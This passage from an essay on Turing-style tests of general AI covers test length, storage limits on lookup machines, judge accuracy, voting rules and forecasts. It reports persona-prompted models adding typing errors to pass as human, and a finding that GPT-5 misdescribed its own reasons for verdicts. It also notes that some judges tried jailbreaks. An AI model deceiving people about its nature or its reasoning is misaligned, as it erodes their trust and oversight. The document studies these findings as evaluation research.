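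On this count, a text chat can cover 55 of the scheme's 100 points. GPT-5 earned 45 of those 55 (82%) but only 12 of the other 45 (27%). All 27 of GPT-4's points were among the 55 a chat can cover. A judge restricted to text would therefore have formed a much better impression of either model than the full assessment gives.

These scores are now old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' official page still listed GPT-5's 57% as the latest score, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a November paper, still relied on their published figures. Newer models may well do better, especially with images and sound. But the last column would stay the same, because it depends on the test, not the model.

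Some of the missing areas matter more than others. A blind or deaf person would lose the marks for visual processing or hearing but wouldn't lack general intelligence. Long-term memory storage is a more serious omission, because a system that can't retain anything new can't learn a job over several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall would still have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero for memory storage, so they recommend reporting the scores for all ten areas.

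A short chat can also hide this weakness, because the whole conversation fits in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The model can then refer back to the judge's first message without storing anything permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and another example is searching the web to make up for unreliable recall. These methods are often useful, but a judge who sees only the correct answer may credit the system with an ability it doesn't have.

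Very little of the scheme requires expertise. Its sample questions include what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, what a positive externality is, and a calculus problem a good school student could solve. GPT-5 lost marks mostly on things that many people without degrees can do. This supports the view that a freshman-level chat leaves out more by testing too few abilities than by avoiding specialist subjects.

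It is less clear how far to trust the scores, since psychologists designed the original tests for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standard procedure makes results repeatable but does not show that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. A person who can recite a long list of words probably has a good general memory, while a model may only have the list in its context window. The same doubt applies to a judge's questions, which also rely on what a good answer would mean from a person.

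Burnell and colleagues suggest a different set of ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition (the ability to understand other people and respond to them appropriately). They would give a system and a large human sample the same unpublished tasks, then show where the system ranks among the people on each faculty. A score below the human median on even one faculty would indicate a significant weakness. They report that researchers still lack good tests for several faculties, including social cognition. A conversation could help test social cognition, since a judge can see how a witness responds to a joke or an awkward remark.

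### Strong mathematics and uneven abilities

In mathematics, the best models are now far beyond student level. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, as 97.6%. According to OpenAI, a more capable unreleased model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society also cautions against crediting any one AI system with abilities spread across several, which matters for any claim about breadth.

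Astra scored lower on other benchmarks, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test for AI agents. Percentages from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable because some tests are harder, and 41.4% could still be better than most people would manage. But these scores do show that near-perfect results on research mathematics don't guarantee near-perfect results on other work.

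Astra's score can also depend on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The difference suggests that some apparent gaps in reasoning are partly problems of memory.

Measuring unevenness properly requires comparing each result with how people do on the same test. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) does this by counting how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average. On a 2025 mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of a strong group of human contestants, which would put it in roughly the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 below the human average,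 in about the bottom 16%.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above average on the puzzles, so the gap between the two shrank from about 3.0 to 1.8. The comparison shows that a model can become more even as it improves, though two tests are too few to establish a trend. Morris, Altman and colleagues note that people are uneven too, and call a model "jagged" only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern.

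A freshman-level conversation can't detect most of these differences. If a judge asks about the shop that raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and a competent student will all say the price ends up 4% lower. Even the broader scheme in *A Definition of AGI* has this problem in mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks, so Astra could not score higher.

Not seeing how good a system is at mathematics matters little when judging whether it is generally intelligent, since ordinary people don't solve research problems either. But if a witness could settle an open problem in mathematics and yet struggled with a simple visual puzzle, it would clearly lack the usual human mix of abilities, and a sensible judge would stop assuming that its good answers carry over to other tasks. When every question stays at freshman level, the same witness can look like an ordinary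 student, so the judge has less reason to look for its weaknesses.

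## How long the questioning must last

A judge who can't ask harder questions can still ask more of them in a longer test. A few minutes may be too short to detect a machine that lacks general intelligence but has many good answers prepared. Philosophers have imagined the extreme case, a machine with a prepared answer for everything.

### Block's machine

In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described how such a machine would work:

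1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words.
2. They keep the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write them as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
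4. The judge types another. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and carries on in this way until the hour is up.

This machine would explain the genie joke, or answer any other question the judge could ask, as well as its programmers could. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of the man's intelligence. If Block is right, Dennett's quick-probe assumption fails for at least one conceivable machine, because this one can answer any question but can't do anything else.

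The obvious objection to a machine that stores every possible conversation is its size. Block supposed, admittedly at random, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's test has room for about 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller version would store only one reply to each thing the judge might type. If half of the sentences are the judge's, the number falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still impractical.

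Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute a definition.

### Shieber's calculation

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore can't logically guarantee intelligence. He asks how long a test the machine could pass in the actual universe.

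He starts with what we can infer from a sample of conversations about the rest. Suppose a machine could reply sensibly in only half of all possible conversations, and a judge tries *k* of them at random. The probability that it does well in more than 75% of the sample is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle most of the conversations nobody tried. If it works by memory alone, it must have stored replies for those too.

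The number of replies it has to store grows exponentially. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five per word, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. Shieber then estimates how much the universe could store:

- The smallest region that could hold one bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre.
- The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume below 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, given the time since the Big Bang.
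- Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.

Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁷⁰ by his rounding, a store of that size could cover only 670 bits of questions. That is about 670 characters or 140 words, less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeats the calculation without the safety margin. Someone speaking 200 words a minute produces 16.67 bits a second, so the rule is:

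longest test in seconds = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ 16.67

The universe's storage comes to about 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ bits, whose logarithm is 610, and 610 ÷ 16.67 gives 36.6 seconds. Shieber also tries other assumptions:

| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| A universe ten times as wide | 37.2 seconds |
| The actual universe | 36.6 seconds |
| Only the part near enough to send a reply before the test ends | about 27 seconds |
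| The same, if surface area limits storage, as work on quantum gravity suggests | about 18 seconds |
| A sphere with a one-mile radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

As the first two rows show, a thousand times more storage adds only 0.6 seconds to the required questioning time. Leaving out some of the conversations doesn't help much either, since a machine that stored only one in a million would save 20 bits, or 1.2 seconds. Summarizing later in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber (2015) calls a test this short "no Turing Test at all".

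These figures are for speech, and people type more slowly. In the five-minute games, a typical judge sent each witness about four messages. If each message had 40 characters, the judge's messages carried about 160 bits, well short of 610. But 2¹⁶⁰ is still about 10⁴⁸ possible conversations. Storing one bit for each, at a terabit per cubic centimetre, would take more than a billion times the volume of Earth.

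Even if keeping the conversation at freshman level halved the information in each word, the longest test a machine could pass using stored conversations would only double, to 73 seconds. Pruss (2024) suggests ruling out stored conversations by limiting a machine's memory to ten times a human's. This would be a sensible precaution, but physical limits on storage already rule them out for any test longer than a minute or so.

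Block and Shieber answer different questions. Block's machine refutes the claim that sensible conversation is intelligence by definition. Shieber's calculation matters more for judging how much evidence an actual pass provides, because a machine that nobody could build does not raise the pass rate of systems without general intelligence.

### What the calculation leaves open

Shieber says that he has defeated only Block's objection and that another might succeed. The calculation applies to machines that look up stored replies, and language models don't do that. A model computes each reply from numbers set during training, called parameters. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each would cover about two and a half seconds of speech if they were a table of stored conversations. LLaMa conversed competently for fifteen minutes, so it must have been producing suitable replies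 to remarks it had never seen.

Producing new replies takes more than looking up stored ones, but it may take much less than general intelligence. Block himself suggested a hybrid machine with a modest store of conversations and a set of tricks like ELIZA's. He pointed out that the machine would not have to be perfect, because people misread sentences, ramble and complain.

His hybrid is a greater danger at freshman level than the full machine. The number of conversations that judges *could* have is astronomical, but they tend to have far fewer, and many of those are alike. Shieber's sampling argument assumes that the judge chooses at random from everything that can be said. A judge who keeps to subjects the machine handles well is watching what he calls a "cooked demo". By the same reasoning, a random sample of freshman-level questions measures only the machine's ability to answer freshman-level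 questions, however many the judge asks.

### What more time can reveal

When a machine composes its own replies, extra time is useful for other reasons, one of which is that it helps separate a reliable system from a nearly reliable one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system answers 99.5% of freshman-level questions acceptably and another answers 99.95%. After 20 questions, they have a 90% and a 99% chance of a perfect record, so a perfect record is weak evidence of which system the judge has met. After 360 questions, or one a minute from three judges for two hours each, the chances are 16% and 84%, so the better system is about five times as likely to have a perfect record. This assumes that the questions are independent, and two hours of small talk would reveal much less.

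A longer conversation also gives a witness more chances to contradict earlier answers. Four answers make 6 pairs to check for consistency, and 120 answers make 7,140. A witness might say early on that she is an only child, then complain an hour later about her brother's wedding. People contradict themselves too, so the judge also needs to question human witnesses to learn how often they do.

Memory for earlier remarks is harder to test than it looks. In the speech trial, Li and colleagues tested it only within clips of up to a minute or so. Even in a two-hour session, a judge and witness who each typed 40 words a minute without pausing would produce only 9,600 words, which fits easily in a current model's context window. To find out whether the witness can retain anything after the session ends, the judge would have to come back the next day and question it without giving it the transcript.

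The best use of a long conversation is to test learning, because the ability to learn new tasks is part of general intelligence. The judge might invent a form of English in which the verb comes first and a noun becomes plural by repetition, so that "the dogs chased the boys" becomes "chased dog dog boy boy". The witness translates a few sentences, and the two talk about something else for half an hour. The judge then adds an exception for animals, whose plurals end in *o* instead. The witness should now translate the same sentence as "chased dogo boy boy" and be able to explain the change. This requires no expertise, but teaching the rules, waiting and then revising them wouldn't fit into four messages.

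A long test might also expose a machine for a reason unrelated to intelligence. Block expected any normal person to get bored and let their attention wander, so a machine that stayed alert throughout could stand out.

There is little direct evidence on session length. When Jones and Bergen extended their games from five minutes to fifteen, LLaMa's and ELIZA's win rates fell slightly, but the drops could be due to chance.

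### The Kurzweil-Kapor rules

Two well-known proposals call for two hours of questioning. The older one comes from the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, which has a stake of $20,000 according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone for it, and together they choose a third member who represents the middle ground.
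2. The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Nobody with machine or genetic enhancements may take part as a human.
3. Each judge questions the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
4. The computer and the foils try to seem as human as possible. They may all invent their life stories.
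5. Each judge says whether each of the four candidates is human or machine. Under the verdict rule, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
6. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). Under the ranking rule, the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.
7. The computer passes only if it satisfies both rules. Kurzweil wins if one does so before the end of 2029.

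The verdict rule is weak by itself. If the three judges each flip a coin, the computer passes half the time, because the chance that exactly two call it human is 3/8 and the chance that all three do is 1/8.

The ranking rule isn't much stricter. If the judges rank the candidates at random, the computer passes 9 times in 16, or 56%, which is above half because ties count in its favour. If the coin flips are independent of the rankings, the computer satisfies both rules 28% of the time.

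Actual judges who know that only one candidate is a machine would probably name the one they ranked least human, so any computer that satisfies the ranking rule would also satisfy the verdict rule. A computer that nobody could tell from a person would then pass 56% of trials. With only three judges, a single trial is weak evidence either way, even after 24 hours of questioning.

The rules require at least three trials per session but give no method for combining the results. If the trials are independent, the same perfect imitator would pass at least one of three 92% of the time, but all three only 18% of the time. The committee's choice between those standards could matter more than the length of the interviews.

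### The Metaculus criteria

The other proposal comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users predict when events will happen. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) depends on three definitions:

- **Long:** the AI talks with the judges for at least two hours without a break.
- **Informed:** every judge and every human foil has an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
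- **Adversarial:** the judges do their best to expose the AI, and the foils do their best to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the foils. The test can take any format, and a credible published report of a well-designed test is enough to settle the question. But only the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can declare the bet's winner.

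These conditions are demanding, but the pass mark is low. In the criteria's example with five foils, the AI passes if at least half of the judges choose a human as their best guess for the machine. It can therefore pass when the other half identify it correctly, which is three times the 17% expected from random guessing among six candidates. Under Turing's comparison, the AI would fail with that result, because the judges can clearly tell the difference.

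A lenient threshold protects a good imitator from bad luck. If ten judges guessed at random among the six candidates, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least five chose a human. The same machine would often fail under the bet's rules.

Neither proposal limits the questions to freshman level. A freshman-level version could still last two hours and use adversarial judges, but it would leave out questions that go deeply into one subject.

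Another Metaculus question, about the first general AI system, also includes a two-hour adversarial test. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the question, participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and the judges should ask "interesting and difficult questions". The test is only one of several requirements, which also include general robotic capabilities.

### Whether anyone has run a two-hour test

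No one appears to have run a two-hour test under either set of rules. Metaculus' question about the long test was still open in October 2025, and so was a market on the bet in June 2026 at Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions. One commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* knew of no planned test, and another expected the Long Now Foundation to arrange one in 2029.

For the bet, the Metaculus forecast comes from Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and an earlier Manifold figure from Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The forecasts are as follows, with the dates on which they stood:

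| Event | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the long, informed, adversarial test (Metaculus) | median of 10 March 2029 | 25 August 2025 |
| The same (Metaculus) | median of 10 May 2029 | 17 October 2025 |
| AI passes the bet's test before 2030 (Barnett) | 85% | 30 October 2025 |
| Kurzweil wins the bet (Manifold) | 60% | 13 July 2025 |
| AI passes the bet's test by the end of 2029 (Manifold) | 54% | 10 June 2026 |
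| First general AI system (Metaculus) | median of February 2033 | 20 June 2026 |

The medians alone don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In October 2025, the middle half of the forecast for the long test ran from November 2026 to October 2033. The forecast for the first general AI system ranged more widely, from March 2029 to June 2041.

*AGI When?*, which concerns any high-quality adversarial test, is less stable. Its expected year moved from 2036 on 7 March 2026 to 2046 on 9 May, which is a good reason to put little weight on either figure.

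Metaculus' figure for the bet is also well above both of Manifold's, but the forecasts come from different people and different dates. Forecasters also have to predict whether somebody will organise the test and prepare a model for it, not just what AI will be able to do. One Manifold commenter doubted that any developer would train an AI to lie as well as the bet requires, and thought Kurzweil might lose for that reason.

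A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecasting group's predictions, saw a wider gap between the test and what people want to predict. Judges might still find ways to recognise an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI that passed might also have little economic effect, perhaps because regulations prevented its use or it cost more than the workers it could replace.

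## Who judges and how verdicts are combined

More time helps a judge only if the judge knows what to look for. Turing described his judges on three occasions, and each time he wanted ordinary people. Some later critics and test designers have preferred experts. Recent studies suggest that most people are poor at telling machines from humans in text, and that a jury of such people can reach a worse verdict than a single judge.

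### What Turing asked of judges

The earliest version of the imitation game, in Turing's 1948 report, was a game of chess. One man, C, played against an opponent in another room and had to work out whether he was playing a second man, A, or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator carried out by hand. Turing wanted A and C to be "rather poor" players, and said he had done an experiment much like this. In 1950 he wrote of an "average interrogator", and in 1952 of a jury who "should not be expert about machines".

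Turing said little about why he wanted non-expert judges. He feared that experts would explain intelligence away, and *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) suggests that he was also challenging critics who felt sure of human superiority. Those critics would find it harder to stay confident if an ordinary person couldn't identify the machine in a blind test.

The choice of weak chess players is harder to explain. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, point out that weaker players tend to search through possible moves, while stronger ones rely more on recognising familiar positions. A weak player would therefore think more like the paper machine, which also searched. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the paper machine played only "a not very bad game", so a strong player in A's place would have been easy to tell apart from it.

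Scholars also disagree about what "average" means. Copeland takes it to exclude people such as computer scientists and psychologists, whose training might make them better at the task. Kabbach notes that Turing wrote of "an average interrogator" in the singular, and reads this mainly as a statistical average over many people's verdicts. Turing did propose using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right, but the two readings are compatible.

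### The case for expert judges

Hayes and Ford complained that Turing's rules specify almost nothing about the judge, although the result depends heavily on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. Kabbach replies that a single judge never decides the outcome, and that averaging smooths out individual differences. But averaging removes only errors that differ from judge to judge. If every judge believes machines never use slang, the average will contain that mistake too.

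Expert judges might make a pass better evidence of general intelligence, depending on their expertise. In the invented figures from earlier, 80% of generally intelligent systems pass and 40% of other systems do, a likelihood ratio of 2. If a panel of experts knows which simple tasks defeat current models, its questions might cut the pass rates to 70% and 5%, raising the ratio to 14. Another panel might know only how models tend to write, and use this to catch nine out of ten of the machines that used to pass, whatever their abilities. The pass rates would then fall to 8% and 4%, so the test would be much harder to pass, but a pass would be no better evidence because the ratio would still be 2.

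Most research on who judges well measures how often judges can tell machines from people. It provides much less evidence about whether judges noticed a lack of ability or only a style of writing.

### Judges who only read

Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), compared three kinds of judge on the same conversations. Undergraduates first played 616 two-party games of up to five minutes. In 395 of them, the witness was a machine, either ELIZA or GPT-4o with one of nine prompts. Another 50 people from the same population each judged 50 transcripts, which is called a displaced test. GPT-4o then judged the transcripts, which is called an inverted test.

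The live judges were right 64% of the time, the readers 60% and GPT-4o 49%. The gap between the live judges and the readers could be due to chance. GPT-4o called 81% of the witnesses human, so it recognised nearly all the people but only a quarter of the machines.

Dennett's argument relies on a judge who can ask questions, and on this evidence asking them made little difference. But the readers, unlike ordinary bystanders, saw a witness's answers to somebody who was trying to expose it. Rathi and colleagues also suggest that the live judges may not have known which questions would be most revealing. If so, the result is better evidence of how these judges questioned witnesses than of what a skilled questioner could achieve.

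The readers did worst when GPT-4o was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes. They called it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. One judge in the study was completely confident that this witness was human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob". Another was just as confident that a real person was a machine, giving the reason "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving". Readers were no more accurate by the end of their 50 transcripts, though nobody had told them which verdicts were right.

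### Models as judges

Newer models are much better at this than GPT-4o was. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turns 557 of the longer games from Jones and Bergen's five-minute trial into a test for machine judges. For each game, the judge reads both transcripts and says which witness was human. The figures for people come from the verdicts of the original live judges.

| Judge | All games | Machine had no persona prompt | Machine had a persona prompt |
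|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | about the same | about the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero is a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, such as how likely a language model would be to choose each word. It did well against language models whether or not they had a persona, but was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, whose stock phrases don't resemble a language model's. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. They may have succeeded against the other machines partly because they came out later than the models they were judging and may have been trained on similar text.

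The psychologist Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test in 1996 to test whether a machine understands minds as people do. A machine would pass if it could tell humans from machines about as well as people can and made the same kinds of mistake. GPTZero is a problem for that idea because it beat every other judge without any apparent understanding of minds. Its score also limits what we can conclude when a machine fails, because verdicts from a jury of GPTZeros would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 as a machine in most of its games without showing what it could do.

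### Differences that people miss

A machine can pass because its text is indistinguishable from a person's, or because the judge overlooked a difference. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate these explanations. They used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each with a question about what a character was thinking or doing. People and GPT models answered the questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers.

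Each judge then saw one story with a human answer and an AI answer. Half the judges had to find the human answer, and the other half had to find the AI answer. 3,824 people made one judgment each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the same pairs for comparison.

The table below gives d′, a measure of sensitivity. It is 0 for a judge who guesses, rises as the judge gets better at telling the answers apart, and is negative for a judge who is consistently wrong. With four judges for each version of a question, it can't go above about 2.6 in this study.

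| Judges | Answers compared | Finding the AI | Finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | Human and GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to recognise than GPT-4's, but a simple statistical model could still distinguish them from human answers with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98% for GPT-4's. The model used 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors.

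The human judges relied partly on answer length, which was an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges still treated length as a sign of AI when they faced GPT-5, whose answers were no longer unusually long. GPT-5's heavier punctuation and lack of typing errors were better clues, but most judges made little use of them. Judges who often used chatbots did better with GPT-5, but only when the task was to find the AI answer.

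Since every answer was correct, the clues had nothing to do with whether the writer had understood the story. Being good at identifying who had written an answer would not make GPT-5 a good judge of intelligence. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 often misdescribed its own reasons. For example, its explanations described detail as a sign of AI, but its verdicts showed the opposite. A jury that included GPT-5 could therefore not rely on the model's explanations.

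The study used single written answers, and nobody had told the models to imitate people. A model trying to pass could add typing errors and leave out punctuation, which is roughly what the successful persona prompts got models to do.

### Whether anyone has tested expert judges

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) comes closest to testing experts directly, though it used written articles. Four readers with little experience of using language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 53% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five readers who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% of the human ones. The majority verdict of those five was right for all 60 articles.

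An article gives a reader far more text than a few chat messages, and the readers had no one to question. No published trial appears to have assigned experts and ordinary people at random to judge the same witnesses in live conversation. Researchers have asked judges how much they know about language models and how often they use chatbots. Neither answer predicted accuracy among Rathi's readers, and Hager and colleagues report no consistent relationship in Jones and Bergen's trial. But self-reported knowledge is not expertise, and these samples probably contained few people who study models' weaknesses for a living.

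Jones and Bergen's most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried jailbreaks, tactics an expert would know. If experts did better only because they used these tactics, fooling them would be stronger evidence that a machine can resist attack, but not necessarily stronger evidence of general intelligence. A useful trial would therefore record whether each expert based the verdict on a failure of reasoning, a refusal or a habit of style.

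### Why more judges may not help

A jury seems safer than a single judge, and sometimes it is. Suppose three judges decide independently, each is right with probability *p*, and the majority verdict counts. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each judge is right 70% of the time, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. If each is right only 27% of the time, it comes to 0.020 + 0.160, or 18%. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet found the general rule, which is that a majority is better than its members when they are right more than half the time and worse when they are right less than half the time. Larger juries strengthen the effect in both directions:

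| Judges | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 55% | Each right 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 27% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 18% |
| 5 | 84% | 59% | 13% |
| 11 | 92% | 63% | 5% |

Jones and Bergen's judges were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt (last column). To do so much worse than guessing, many of them must have shared a mistaken idea of how people write, such as that humans are casual and machines are polite. A jury of 11 such judges would almost always follow the stereotype.

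Deciding by majority vote can make a jury more accurate than a single judge against one machine and less accurate against another. In the Inverse Turing Bench games, people were right 69% of the time when the machine had no persona and 40% when it had one. A majority vote of three independent judges would raise the first figure to about 77% and lower the second to about 35%. Testing a jury only on machines without personas would therefore overstate its reliability against machines with them.

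The formula also assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but people who share a stereotype do not. In Rathi's study, the readers agreed with the live judges' verdicts 68% of the time. Given each group's accuracy, they would have agreed only about 54% of the time if their mistakes had been independent. In an earlier version of the study, in which readers and live judges came from different populations, they agreed 55% of the time. Judges with similar backgrounds seem to make similar mistakes, so a jury of 11 classmates provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

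Averaging verdicts over many games, as Kabbach thinks Turing intended, avoids the problem with majority verdicts. If judges are right in 27% of 100 games, they will probably be right in about 27% of 1,000. The extra games make the figure more precise without making the judges look better or worse than they are. The average also shows that the judges did worse than guessing, which a majority verdict of "human" would hide.

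Other voting rules change the score expected by chance. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the Turing Game, in which two humans and a machine talk to one another with no separate judge. The humans win only if both identify the machine. Two people guessing independently would win a quarter of their games, so a machine that was merely indistinguishable from a human would win 75%. The humans can improve their odds by working together, for example by building on each other's remarks, but if one trusts the machine and persuades the other, both will be wrong.

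### Choosing the human witnesses

In a three-party test, the machine's win rate depends on the human it competes with. A person who gives dull or evasive answers makes the machine look better. This is one reason Jones and colleagues used a two-party design for their GPT-4 trial, in which they instructed the human witnesses to persuade the judge that they were human. This design doesn't remove the problem entirely, because researchers still need human witnesses for comparison.

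The instructions matter because people don't always try to seem human. In the online game *Human or Not?*, which about 1.5 million people played, each player chatted with a partner for two minutes, then guessed whether the partner was human. According to Temtsin and colleagues, players could pretend to be chatbots to mislead their partners. Players identified the real chatbots 60% of the time. When people deliberately act like machines, human witnesses look less human as a group, so a chatbot needs less skill to match their score.

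Telling foils to seem human creates a different problem. Kabbach points out that they then behave as they think a normal person should, which may not be how they normally talk. A student might add jokes or spelling mistakes to convince the judge. The judge would then be comparing the machine with someone who is acting, and could easily be wrong to choose the more ordinary-sounding witness.

The obvious foils for a freshman-level test are first-year students with no special expertise. The 1948 game followed a similar principle by pairing a modest chess machine with a weak human player. If the organisers used professors instead, a judge might identify the human from the quality of the answers, and the machine would fail for being only as good as a student. Choosing unusually inarticulate students would make the test too easy to pass.

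The judge and the foil also need some common background, or the judge may mistake an unfamiliar way of talking for a machine's. Kabbach cites an online forum user who proposed catching machines with a passing reference to September 11th, and another who objected that most of the world's population would miss it. Shared background can also help the judge too much. Undergraduates in San Diego could ask about their own campus, and two friends could recognize each other by a private joke. Temtsin and colleagues recruited everyone from one university but kept participants apart before each game, and excluded a trial in which two of them knew each other.

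Kabbach doubts that organisers can guarantee a shared culture in a test that allows any question. Limiting questions to freshman level helps a little, because introductory physics is much the same everywhere. It helps less with questions about roommates or broken promises, where students in Nairobi and San Diego may expect different answers.

### Games with no machine and the problem of proving no difference

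Organisers can check their judges by running some games with two human witnesses and no machine. As Hayes and Ford observed, a judge who has to pick the machine in such a game will always mislabel a person. The results would show which kinds of people judges tend to mistake for machines. They would also show whether a judge's confidence means anything, since any confidence in these games is misplaced.

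Temtsin and colleagues recommend the man-and-woman game, another control without a machine, because Turing used it for scoring. But their baseline is imprecise: with only 37 games, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 59%. Judges in that game also look for different clues, so it is less useful for finding out what makes them suspect a machine.

A small trial can reveal a large difference but cannot show that there is none. Temtsin and colleagues describe a trial in which judges recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. Judges who guessed would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so ten games were enough to show that the judges had noticed a difference. Suppose instead that a machine wins 6 of 20 games. Its 30% win rate isn't quite significantly below 50%, because a perfect imitator would do that badly about 6% of the time. A rule that passes any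 machine whose win rate is not significantly below chance would pass this one, mostly because the trial was so small.

A better rule would use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the judges' accuracy is close to 50%. At the usual 5% error rate, researchers would need about 215 games to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy against a perfect imitator is within 10 percentage points of 50%, and about 860 games to show that it is within 5 points. The result would still apply only to judges like those in the trial. For example, Zhao's 12-feature model could recognise GPT-5's answers when most people did little better than guess.

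### An expert panel with money at stake

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim (Microsoft, 2025). Earlier terms had used a financial test. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), documents reported in 2024 defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

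A great deal depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a verdict that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft from a verdict that it had not, so they wanted outsiders to decide. But the announcement named no members, criteria or voting rule. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how such a group would reach a decision. The jury calculation shows that the voting rule alone could decide the verdict. If AGI had arrived and each of three independent experts had a 70% chance of recognising it, the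 panel would verify it 78% of the time by majority vote, but only 34% if the vote had to be unanimous.

Unlike Turing's jury, the panel would have consisted of experts who knew that the system was a machine, and the announcement did not limit them to conversation. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that a properly run Turing test could help with legal and commercial decisions of this kind. The test could supply one piece of evidence, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and a panel using that definition would also need to see the system do such work.

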